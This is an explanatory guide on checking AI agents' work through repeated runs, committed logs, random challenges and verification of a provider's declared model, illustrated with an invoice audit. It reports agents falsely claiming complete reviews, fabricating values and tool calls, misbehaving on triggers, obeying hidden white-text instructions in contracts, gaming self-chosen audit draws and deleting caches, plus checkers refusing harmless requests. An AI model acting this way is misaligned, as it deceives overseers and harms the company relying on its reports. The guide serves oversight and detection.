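Voting can work even if most runs are wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of finding the right amount and a 10% chance of giving each of seven wrong amounts. In 25 runs, the right amount gets seven or eight votes on average and each wrong one gets two or three, so the right amount usually wins. If each run instead has a 40% chance of giving the same wrong amount, that amount usually wins, and adding more runs makes this more likely.

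Mathematics often meets this condition, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems when PaLM-540B, an older Google model, took a vote over 40 answers instead of giving one. This gain came from counting votes alone, so programs that filter out wrong answers, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit for the success of combining answers in mathematics, can't be the whole explanation. But they are right that mathematical mistakes can also cluster. When the most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65 to 87% of all wrong answers on the MATH benchmark and 20 to 63% on the AIME problems, depending on the model.

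Voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each GPQA question from two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. On most of these questions, the model occasionally gave the right answer but gave a wrong one more often. Large gains on fewer questions, up to 70 points, outweighed the losses. Voting on the invoices can likewise make the whole list more accurate while making the result worse for every invoice under a badly worded clause.

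### Choosing what a person reviews

Agreement is often more useful for deciding which answers to check than for choosing an answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times each on 200 questions that required them to search for documents and combine facts. A vote among three runs was only 0.1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than a single run. But when all three runs agreed, three of the models were right 87 to 88% of the time, 6 to 14 points better than a single run. All three runs agreed on 54 to 62% of the questions.

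Mehta's figures for GPT-5 imply that, on 1,000 such tasks, the three runs would agree on 552, and about 66 of those answers (12%) would be wrong. They would disagree on the other 448, and a majority vote would get about 133 of those (30%) wrong. A person who reviews only the disputed tasks would see 45% of the work and about two thirds of the errors.

Agreement between runs isn't a useful sign of accuracy for every model. Gemini 3 Pro was right 73.4% of the time when its three runs agreed, barely more than the 72.2% for a single run. If a company has old tasks to test its agents on, it should do so before relying on this method.

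Agreement can also save computing time. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed on it, and drawing all 64 otherwise. This was almost as accurate as always drawing 64, but used only 63% of the samples for one model and 71% for the other.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of the polling study, suggests treating agreement among models as a warning that a question needs more checking. For the invoices, disagreement is the more practical warning, because sending the accountant every invoice on which the runs agree would save little work. But the accountant should also see some of those invoices, or a mistake that all the runs share will never be found.

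### Misbehaviour at random and on cue

So far we have assumed that the replicas are honest. Suppose instead that an agent invents verdicts without reading the contracts in a random share q of its runs. If the first run is bad, a second run is honest with probability 1 − q, and comparing the two then shows a conflict, provided the invented verdicts differ somewhere from the honest ones. With q at 10%, one extra run exposes 90% of bad first runs, and two extra runs expose 99%.

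Suppose the agent invents verdicts only when a task has more than 500 files. If 10% of the company's tasks are that large, a single run misbehaves as often as before. But every copy receives the same files, so either all of them misbehave or none does. Two runs that misbehave at random conflict on 18% of tasks and are both bad on 1%, whereas the trigger makes both runs bad on 10% of tasks and never causes a conflict.

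Copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer without communicating. They have the same weights and receive the same task, so they react to it in the same way, much as two copies of a spreadsheet with the same faulty formula show the same wrong total. A shared motive would have the same effect. If training has left a model inclined to hide its own past mistakes, every copy that comes across such a mistake has the same reason to hide it, including a copy that the company uses as a reviewer. Keeping the runs apart stops them from copying each other's answers, but it doesn't remove a mistake or motive they already share.

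More runs help catch only the misbehavior that varies randomly between runs. If 1% of tasks contain a trigger that makes the agent misbehave every time, and the agent also misbehaves in 2% of its runs on the other tasks, a second run exposes about 65% of bad first runs. Further runs cannot raise this above about 66%. A common cause limits the detection of honest mistakes in the same way.

Comparing runs can still reveal triggered misbehaviour if the copies invent different things. Three runs that make up amounts for the same unread invoices will rarely agree, but they will match perfectly if they all report "no overpayment" instead. False reports that need no details are therefore the most dangerous, and in most audits a report of this kind is also the most common verdict.

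An instruction hidden in a shared file works like a trigger, but it comes from outside. A supplier could add a line of white text to its contract saying that an auditor has approved these invoices and that the reader should report them as correct. People won't see the line, but every replica that reads the file will receive it. Using replicas built on different models offers some protection, since one may ignore the instruction and give a conflicting answer, but several may still obey it.

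To look for triggers, the verifier has to change the task instead of repeating it. One run could receive the invoices in 20 batches of 50. Another could receive only the dates, amounts and payment terms, with no free text and with codes replacing the suppliers' names. If a verdict changes when an irrelevant detail changes, something other than the contract is influencing it. This method finds only the triggers that somebody thought to vary, and some triggers can't be removed because they are part of the task.

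### What a disagreement proves

If two runs have the same documents and the contract allows only one answer, at least one run is wrong when one reports an overpayment of €300 on invoice 412 and the other reports none. Both are wrong if the true figure is €240. The disagreement doesn't show which run to believe, and it isn't evidence of dishonesty by itself.

Disagreements between runs set a minimum for the number of errors. When two runs differ on six yes-or-no verdicts, they have made at least six mistakes between them, or at least three each on average. The true number could be higher, because mistakes that both runs make don't show up as disagreements.

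Comparing runs doesn't verify what each one reports about its own work. If one run reports that it opened all 1,000 contracts and another reports that it opened 640, both reports may be true, since each describes only its own run. For the same reason, two runs that both report opening every contract don't confirm each other. The verifier has to check each report against that run's log.

Some disagreements are harmless. In Mehta's experiment, the automatic scoring marked "Pasek and Paul" as wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Mismatches of this kind made up about 30% of the cases in which a model seemed consistently wrong on a hard question. Two runs may also differ because the ledger changed between them, or because the task allows several good answers.

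When a contract has two reasonable readings, the disagreement reveals a problem with the contract, not the agent. Sorting the disputed items by clause before reading them helps, because if all six disputed invoices depend on the discount clause, the accountant has one decision to make instead of six.

Agents vary more in some parts of their work than in others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but 0.69 for the values they entered, such as a date or a search term. So two runs that used the same tools in the same order may have searched different months. Some of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so part of this variation was probably legitimate.

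A single deviating run is weak evidence of anything worse than chance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models changed their answers at least once on a large share of GPQA questions when the researchers drew new samples or changed the examples in the prompt. Ten fresh runs on only the disputed item take little compute and give the verifier better evidence. A split of six to four suggests that the item is hard or ambiguous. If all ten agree with each other and not with the deviating run, that run probably made a slip or misbehaved at random, and the verifier may be able to tell which from its log. The deviating run may also have been the only one to notice something, so somebody should still read the contract.

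Comparing runs doesn't reveal a failure that repeats in every run. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. The benchmark's scoring showed both models' failures, but a company without an answer key might have noticed only the Qwen model's inconsistency and mistaken the Doubao model's steady results for reliability.

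### Common patterns and the next check

| What the verifier sees | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of one model agree | The answer is right; the model prefers a wrong answer; a trigger | Read some of the agreed items against the documents; add a different model |
| Different models agree, but an outside record contradicts them | Missing data, a faulty file reader, a hidden instruction, or an error in the outside record | Inspect the files that all the runs used; repeat the work from another data source |
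| One run differs from the rest | A slip; random misbehaviour; the only right answer | Read the disputed item, then that run's log |
| Fresh runs keep splitting on the same item | A hard item or an unclear clause | Have a person decide what the clause means, then rerun every item that depends on it |
| The copies of one model agree, and another model differs | A quirk of one model; a weaker second model | Read the source; compare both models on old tasks |
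| The verdicts match but the amounts differ | Rounding or format; different readings of the terms; invented figures | Recalculate a few amounts from the contract |
| The answer changes with the order of the files or options | A preference for a position | Shuffle the order in every run and count votes by content |
| The answer changes when a name or a note is removed | A trigger; a hidden instruction; a detail that did matter | Search the removed text for instructions; have a person judge whether it is relevant |
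| The results match but the accounts of the work differ | Different methods; a false report | Compare each account with the host's log of that run |

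## Demanding evidence from an agent

Comparing runs can't confirm an agent's claims about its own work, such as that it opened all 1,000 contracts. To test such a claim, the verifier has to ask for something the agent would be very unlikely to have unless it had done the work.

### Why a report is not enough

For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists fabricated results among the incidents.

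The 44 incidents are a selection, so they don't give a rate. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the most interesting, and it took 21 of the other incidents from documents that one developer, Anthropic, had published about its models. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by the time it published its July figures, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), but its count relies on people noticing incidents and posting about them on X.

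An experiment gives a better idea of how often reports are false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted into each model's context window (the text it can take in at once), all the tools worked, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues compared the final reports with the recorded tool calls. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the model.

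In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The agent therefore opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if it reported a complete review in all 366, such a claim would be true less than half the time.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Part of that gap may come from differences in the tasks' difficulty. The researchers also made the tasks deliberately demanding, because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to every job. The tasks do resemble a job like reviewing a thousand contracts.

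### From commitment to evidence

For the invoices, the full procedure has six steps.

1. The verifier fixes the items and the form of an entry. The 1,000 invoice numbers come from the company's ledger, not from the agent. Each entry must give the clause and its page, the delivery date, the amount due and the amount paid, or else "not checked" and a reason.
2. The agent commits to its findings, with one entry for each invoice, and to its log.
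3. The verifier draws invoice numbers with a random generator that the agent can't read or influence.
4. The agent produces the entries for those invoices and the pages on which they rest.
5. The verifier compares each entry with the commitment, then with a source that the agent can't alter, such as the company's own scans and the bank's statements.
6. A missing or changed entry counts as a failure. The agent may explain it but not replace it.

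Suppose the draw includes invoice 618, for €1,000. The agent's entry cites clause 7.2 on page 4, which grants a 3% discount for payment within 30 days. It gives 4 March as the delivery date, €970 as the amount due and €1,000 as the amount paid. The accountant finds the clause on page 4, the same delivery date on the delivery note and a €1,000 payment on 1 April in the bank statement, so the entry passes. But the invoice is dated 26 February, so the company paid 28 days after delivery and 34 days after the invoice date. Whether it overpaid depends on when the 30 days begin, which the contract leaves unclear. The accountant has confirmed the facts the agent cited, but not its reading of the clause.

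The simplest commitment is to hand over the whole record, since the agent can't change a copy that the verifier already holds. Hashes are useful when the record is too large to send or contains other customers' data. Instead of sending a hash for every entry, the agent can combine them in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. For 1,000 entries this takes ten rounds. To reveal one entry later, the agent sends it with the ten neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recalculate the final one. A log of a million entries would need 20.

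The agent has to commit to the entries themselves. If it commits only to the statement "I checked all 1,000 invoices", it can wait until the ten invoice numbers are drawn, check those ten properly and send perfect evidence. If it has committed to all 1,000 entries, it can't replace an entry after the draw without being caught, because the new entry won't match the old hash.

The source of the random numbers matters just as much. Some systems save a step by having a program calculate the item numbers from the commitment. The agent can then try different commitments in private, changing an irrelevant character each time, until the program selects only entries that it did honestly. If it invented 200 of the 1,000 entries, it needs about nine attempts on average to get past a draw of ten, and about 800 to get past a draw of thirty. A computer can make 800 attempts in well under a second. The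 verifier can prevent this by drawing the numbers itself, only once, after the agent has made its commitment.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

A language model can write a plausible entry for an invoice with almost no effort. A challenge works only if faking an entry that passes it takes about as much effort as honest work, so that the agent gains nothing by faking. Checking an entry must also take much less effort than producing one, or the verifier might as well do the whole job.

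Websites use a similar asymmetry against spam. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes proof-of-work systems, which make each visitor solve a computational puzzle that takes effort to solve but almost none to check. Invoices contain no such puzzles, so the verifier has to choose facts that take work to find but little to check.

An agent can write "I read contract 618 carefully" without opening the contract, and nobody can check the claim. A clause number is better evidence, but if most suppliers use the same standard contract, an agent that has read three of them can guess the rest. A delivery date doesn't help if the agent could have copied it from the ledger. A delivery note number that appears only in the scanned document is easy to look up and practically impossible to guess.

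Even that number shows only that the agent obtained it. A single search command can pull the delivery note numbers out of 1,000 text files without the agent reading anything else. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read fewer than half of the lines. Questions that depend on the whole document are harder to answer with a search. The verifier can ask, for example, whether a later amendment changes clause 7.2 and, if so, on which page. The agent has to look through the contract to the end to answer "no" reliably. An accountant with the paper copy can check the answer in a few minutes.

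### Completeness and soundness

A good challenge is complete and sound. It is complete if an agent that did the work properly passes with high probability. It is sound if an agent that didn't do the work passes only with low probability, which is called the soundness error. In the example of the coin and the squares, completeness is perfect because an agent that did the work always passes, and the soundness error is 1/2 for each toss.

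If a cheating agent passes each challenge with probability s, and the challenges are independent, it passes k of them with probability s^k. For the agent that invented 200 of 1,000 entries, s is 0.8 if the verifier recognises every invented entry. If the verifier recognises only half of them, s rises to 0.9, and the chance of passing thirty challenges rises from 0.1% to 4%. Checking each entry more carefully can therefore help more than checking more entries.

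Catching a small fraud takes far more draws than catching a large one. An agent that invented only ten of the 1,000 entries passes thirty challenges about 74% of the time. The verifier would have to draw about 260 different invoices to catch it with 95% probability.

Completeness is easy to neglect. Suppose that 1% of honest entries fail for innocent reasons, such as an illegible page. If all thirty entries must pass, more than a quarter of honest agents fail. The verifier can allow one or two failures, but this also makes it easier for a cheating agent to pass.

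| Rule for thirty items | Honest agent passes | Agent that invented 200 of 1,000 entries passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures allowed | 74% | 0.1% |
| One failure allowed | 96% | 1% |
| Two failures allowed | 99.7% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the verifier recognises every invented entry and that the cheat's honest entries always pass. If only one of the first thirty items fails, it is often better to draw another thirty before deciding.

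### When challenges are not independent

Multiplying s by itself far underestimates the agent's chance of passing every challenge if one trick works on all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent can edit the folder in which the verifier looks things up, so that all its inventions pass. Otherwise it passes each challenge half the time. Its overall chance of passing a single challenge is then 55%, and multiplying would put its chance of passing ten at 0.55^10, or 0.25%. The true chance is about 10%, and adding more challenges can't bring it below 10%. The remedy is to check against different sources, such as the bank's records for some items and the suppliers' paper documents for others.

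How the verifier draws the items can also make them dependent. Suppose 100 suppliers have ten invoices each, and the agent invented all the entries for 20 of them. If the verifier saves time by picking one supplier at random and checking all ten of its invoices, the agent escapes 80% of the time. If the verifier draws ten invoices at random from the whole list, the agent escapes only about 11% of the time.

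Letting an agent resubmit rejected work also makes a false report more likely to pass. If each version of a false report has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is about 40%. An automatic system that returns rejected work with the message "try again" allows these repeated attempts. The verifier should count the attempts and ask for more evidence after each failure.

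### Which evidence deserves more trust

| Evidence | Example for an invoice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A result that the verifier can recompute | The amount due, from the price, quantity and discount | The inputs or the reading of the clause are wrong |
| A record held by a third party | The bank's statement | The record is incomplete, or the agent can write to it |
| The agent's own log | A list of the files it opened | The agent opened a file but read little of it, or the log is false |
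| The agent's explanation | "I applied clause 7.2 to every invoice" | The agent can invent it at no cost |

Recomputing a sum or the output of a small program comes first because the verifier doesn't have to trust anyone's account of the calculation. But rerunning the language model itself tests who produced an output more than whether the output is true.

Third-party records can expose a convincing but false claim. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs in a test where agents handle customer-service requests. One agent said it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that access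 to an outside record discourages or corrects false reports, but the evidence comes from one domain, and Advani notes that more such settings are needed to establish the cause.

Reading the whole transcript was much less reliable than checking the database. Advani had five language models judge whether the agent had completed its task. Even with the full task specification, their best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing phrases led to wrong judgments. A simple program that learned from word frequencies in labelled examples scored 0.83 on new tasks, which is good enough for choosing which cases to check but not for deciding them.

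An agent's log is weaker evidence than outside records because its reliability depends on who wrote it. METR found no incident among its 44 in which the agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That may not remain true. METR later investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The host computer's log is much better evidence, as long as the agent can't access it. A verifier who controls the host can copy that log as soon as the run ends and doesn't need a hash of it.

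### Asking the agent about its work

Follow-up questions are the easiest challenge to make, and researchers have tried them on language models since 2023. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on the answers. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen and colleagues had one model question another about a claim and look for contradictions. Both experiments tested statements made in conversation, not long tasks involving tools.

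Some recent work ignores the model's answer and examines its internal activity instead. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model that question about its last message and reads its internal activity as it answers yes or no. The median balanced accuracy across the tested models was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking "Were you being honest with that response?" instead lowered the median to 0.79, though which wording worked better varied from model to model.

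The follow-up question doesn't always help. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added an exchange in which the model confirms that it responded truthfully, then applied a lie detector to the model's internal activity. The exchange made little difference on the kind of data the detector had been trained on. On other data, it improved detection for Llama models on one set of statements and worsened it for Qwen models.

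A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't see the model's internal activity. Even if it could, a lie detector based on that activity with an accuracy of 0.82 would raise many false alarms. If the detector caught 82% of lies and cleared 82% of honest reports, and one report in 20 contained a lie, about four out of five alarms would be false.

The company can still ask ordinary questions, but it has to decide which session should answer them. In the original session, the agent can see its report and keep its answers consistent with it, even if the report is false. A separate session of the same model has no memory of the work, so if the verifier asks it, "Did you open contract 618?", it can only guess.

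A separate session is more useful for reading documents. The verifier can give it the log and the list of claims, but not the agent's explanations, and ask which line of the log supports each claim. It can also put the same narrow question to both sessions, such as "On what date did the supplier deliver the goods on invoice 618?", and let the new session look it up. If the answers differ, an accountant opens the delivery note. If they match, the verifier has a second reading by the same model, which may share the first one's mistakes. The questions are best used to choose where to look, with the document deciding who is right. (Having two agents argue before a judge is a method for settling a dispute once it has arisen.)

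### How challenges fail

Agents can fabricate evidence as well as results. After a tool failed, agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The most important factor was whether the tool returned an explicit error, because agents that received one reported it honestly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise traces the fabrication to the moment an agent first accepts faulty data without noticing the fault. For example, if the program that reads the contracts returns a blank page for contract 618, the agent may fill in the usual 3% discount. A verifier who checks against the same program's output sees the same blank page, and so has to check against the scan instead.

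In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report a failure cut dishonest replies about tenfold. It also gave the agent a fixed phrase, which a program can search for. This is why the entries allow "not checked". But letting agents admit that work is unfinished isn't enough by itself. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, no tool had failed and the agents were free to admit that they hadn't finished, but most of those that left files unopened didn't say so.

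Omissions are harder to challenge than false statements, because there is no sentence to test. If the verifier draws only from the 37 invoices that the agent flagged, it can find false alarms but not overpayments that the agent missed. It has to draw from the other 963 as well. If the agent missed three overpayments among those, 30 random draws would include at least one of them only about 9% of the time. Drawing from the ledger also can't reveal an invoice that is missing from the ledger. To find one, the verifier has to start from another list, such as the bank's payments. The verifier can also plant invoices with known errors to measure how much the agent misses.

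A challenge can also succeed but have no effect because its result is lost before it reaches the person or program that decides. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when one model makes a claim, others shorten it, and a final model approves or refuses an action. One such action is giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. The final model reads either that the planning agent asserts the action is authorised, with the claim marked "UNVERIFIED", or simply that the action is authorised. Across 40 such actions, removing the "UNVERIFIED" mark raised the approval rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 9% to 98% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 6% to 98.5%.

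The mark can be lost without anyone deliberately removing it. When models compressed notes for storage in an agent's memory, 36 to 90% of the notes lost the warning's meaning, depending on the model. Hu then connected a summariser, a memory and a final checker in a chain. Three checkers had approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the mark was intact, but they approved 57 to 81% at the end of the chain.

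With the mark in place, these checkers also refused 47 to 100% of harmless requests. The word "unverified" seems to have made them cautious about everything, so the low rates at the start don't show that they were good checkers. A better summariser preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time, yet the checkers still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions. Most of the models in the study are small and now old, but newer agents also pass on claims they haven't checked. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own statement that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from subagents (agents it gives parts of a task to) without verifying them.

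Telling the final model to reject unverified claims didn't work reliably. Some models remained vulnerable, and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching each claim's verification status to it as structured data. For the invoices, only the checking program could set a separate status field to "checked", and the payment program would reject any item without that value, so a word dropped from a summary wouldn't change what the company pays.

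### Fixed rules in a small pilot

Checking a rule such as "no payment without a checked status" doesn't require a language model. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tests how much such checks can do. It starts from the usual design, in which an agent alternates between a thought and a tool call until it decides it has finished, and adds separate checks that the agent can't overrule. One fixed rule tests whether the agent's answer appears anywhere in the text its tools returned. Another kind of check asks a language model a question, but only about work that has already passed the fixed rules.

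The agents had to answer questions that needed four linked searches. In one, the agent had to name an explorer's son, and it could identify the explorer only after finding out on which continent a certain person was born. Without the checks, the agents answered none of the ten questions, and every run continued until it hit a limit. The version with checks but no separate planning stage answered eight and declined the other two. Fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections that Afoud and Wu observed, without extra model calls.

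The pilot had 47 runs, five different questions and one small model of 8 billion parameters. Afoud and Wu added the fixed rules together with other controls, such as a block on repeated actions, and acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Most importantly for a verifier, the unchecked agents never got far enough to give a confident wrong answer. The pilot shows that simple rules can make a weak agent stop for a stated reason, but whether they catch a plausible false report remains untested.

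A fixed rule also misses any mistake it wasn't written to catch. If the rule requires €970 to appear somewhere in the documents, an agent can satisfy it by citing another item that costs €970. A stricter rule, which would take only a few lines of code, would require the amount to equal the invoice total minus the discount in the cited clause.

### Challenges that test only who is answering

Some challenges are meant to identify what kind of respondent is answering. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle with distorted letters or pictures that many websites show, is supposed to tell people from programs. Xu and Li propose a similar test for websites that allow AI agents but not simple scripts.

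The program uses a secret random seed to make up a small world of names and values, then generates a long report about it from a template and a question in ordinary language. It already has the answer because it made up the facts. A language model can work out the answer from the report, but a script with fixed rules should fail. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

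Passing this test shows that a language model took part in that exchange. It doesn't show that the model opened a single invoice, and the rest of the session could even be a script that forwards the puzzles to a model. A digital signature on a request is similarly limited because it identifies only the operator who holds the key. Neither method shows which model did the work.

Names and labels are even weaker evidence, but agents act on them. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one agent, the orchestrator, distribute work among four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. In some tasks, they changed a subagent's displayed model name or family but not the model itself. Swapping the family labels made the orchestrator get the risky subagent's response nearly three times as often. In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and the orchestrator let a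 subagent wrongly labelled as part of its own model family run a script that deleted every cache directory. Another subagent checked the script only after the deletion.

The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average when another subagent contradicted it. Verifying before acting helped only if the surrounding software passed enough evidence back to the orchestrator. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried. A company can do the same with the invoices by removing the model's name from each entry before the accountant, or another agent, checks it.

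## Checking that the declared model produced the output

A company that rents a model receives text labeled with the model's name, and the provider controls both the text and the label. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or compressing the declared one, for example by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. It could also add instructions to the company's prompt, or return text that the model didn't generate.

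Mistakes can have the same effect as fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, tested other companies' versions of it and found that some were only 61 to 72% similar to its own, by a rough measure of how the model called tools. At Anthropic, a bug that kept a model from choosing the most likely words went unnoticed for weeks.

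A checker can run the declared model on the same prompt and compare the two texts, but they often differ even when everybody is honest.

### Why a rerun gives different text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then picks a token partly at random. Two runs with the same seed can make the same random choices. The verifier can also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest logit. But neither method guarantees the same text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

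The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

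A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums into parts and adds the parts in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. Providers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can change the order of additions in the company's run. Some models send each token through only a few of their components, called experts, and the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts a token uses.

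Rounding differences between runs are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. After a simple rerun, the verifier can't tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or from a cheaper model.

### Making every run identical

If every honest run gives exactly the same result, any difference is a fault. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that works this way. It runs the model on one type of GPU, with fixed driver and library versions. Its own code adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and each request specifies the seed. The verifier can then rerun the request and compare hashes.

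In the developers' tests, 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs matched exactly, and the special code slowed each answer by only 1.8%. But no run on an H100 matched the same run on an older A100. Many of the texts may still have been identical, because the hash in the main experiment also covered the logits, which differed by about 0.0000001.

Exact comparison can also make a hardware fault look like fraud. During testing, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory was changing their results, and they solved this by making sure error correction was on.

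When runs are identical, a verifier can also check only part of a text. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) give the model the original prompt and the provider's text up to some point, have it generate the next stretch, and compare that with what the provider sent. Generating a 792-token answer with Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds, and regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. The check was 12.4 times faster only because it covered 6% of the text.

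A check of the last 50 tokens can easily miss a change made earlier. The verifier continues from the provider's own text, so the ending still matches if the provider forged the middle but generated the ending honestly. Chong and colleagues therefore simulate several verifiers who each check random segments. If the provider has changed 2 of 20 segments, ten verifiers who check two segments each catch it 88% of the time. They can miss the change because they sometimes pick the same segments, while one verifier who checks all 20 segments does the same amount of work and always catches it. The scheme makes sense if many parties each want to do a little checking, but less so for a company that checks alone.

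This method also needs identical hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one Nvidia GPU and checked it on a different model, the check failed. (Verde, a system for settling disputes, avoids this by fixing the order of additions across different hardware.)

### Allowing for rounding

A verifier who can't copy the provider's hardware has to decide how large a difference rounding can explain. Token-DiFR, the main method Karvonen and colleagues propose, does this in four steps.

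1. **Share a seed.** The provider and the verifier generate the same random numbers from it. At each position, the model's software adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total.
2. **Find the reference model's choice.** The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished text to a trusted copy of the model. It adds the same random numbers to the logits and sees which token this copy would have picked at each position.
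3. **Score each token.** If the provider's token is the same, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the total for the verifier's token minus the total for the provider's token, up to a fixed maximum that stops one odd token from dominating.
4. **Compare the average with a threshold.** The verifier sets the threshold beforehand, using scores from honest runs on hardware and software that it accepts.

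Suppose the agent is explaining when the 30 days for a discount begin, and the next word could be "delivery", "invoice" or "receipt". On the verifier's machine, the totals are 4.80 for "delivery", 5.10 for "invoice" and 3.10 for "receipt", so the verifier expects "invoice". The provider's score is the difference between the total for "invoice" and the total for the word it returned, which is 0 for "invoice", 0.30 for "delivery" and 2.00 for "receipt". Rounding rarely changes a total by much, so it can change the output from "invoice" to "delivery" but is unlikely to change it to "receipt".

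The verifier follows the provider's text even where its own token would differ, so one mismatch doesn't disrupt the comparison of later tokens. It can also process every position in a single pass instead of generating the text token by token. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such a pass has three to five times the throughput of normal generation. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest.

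A compressed model also picks the expected token most of the time, so the verifier needs many tokens to detect the compression. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the average score in honest runs with the same inference software was between 0.00 and 0.02, depending on the hardware. After compression to 4 bits, it was 0.05.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, the probability that text from the compressed model scores higher than honest text of the same length. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC for 4-bit compression was 0.9993. That figure covers all thresholds, including those with many false alarms. When they considered only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, it fell to 0.9768, which works out to catching about 95% of compressed samples. With 100 tokens, the test would catch about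 58%, and with 1,000 tokens, nearly all.

If only one sample in 100 comes from a compressed model, about half the alarms from a 300-token test are false. The verifier should therefore test a flagged provider on another thousand tokens before accusing it.

Smaller changes are harder to detect, especially when the honest runs used to set the threshold came from different hardware. In that case, the verifier couldn't detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the provider and verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough.

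Someone also has to decide which runs count as honest. The same Qwen model, run uncompressed in Hugging Face software, differed from the reference about as much as a version with its working memory compressed to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis because a threshold high enough to accept them would also have accepted some compressed runs.

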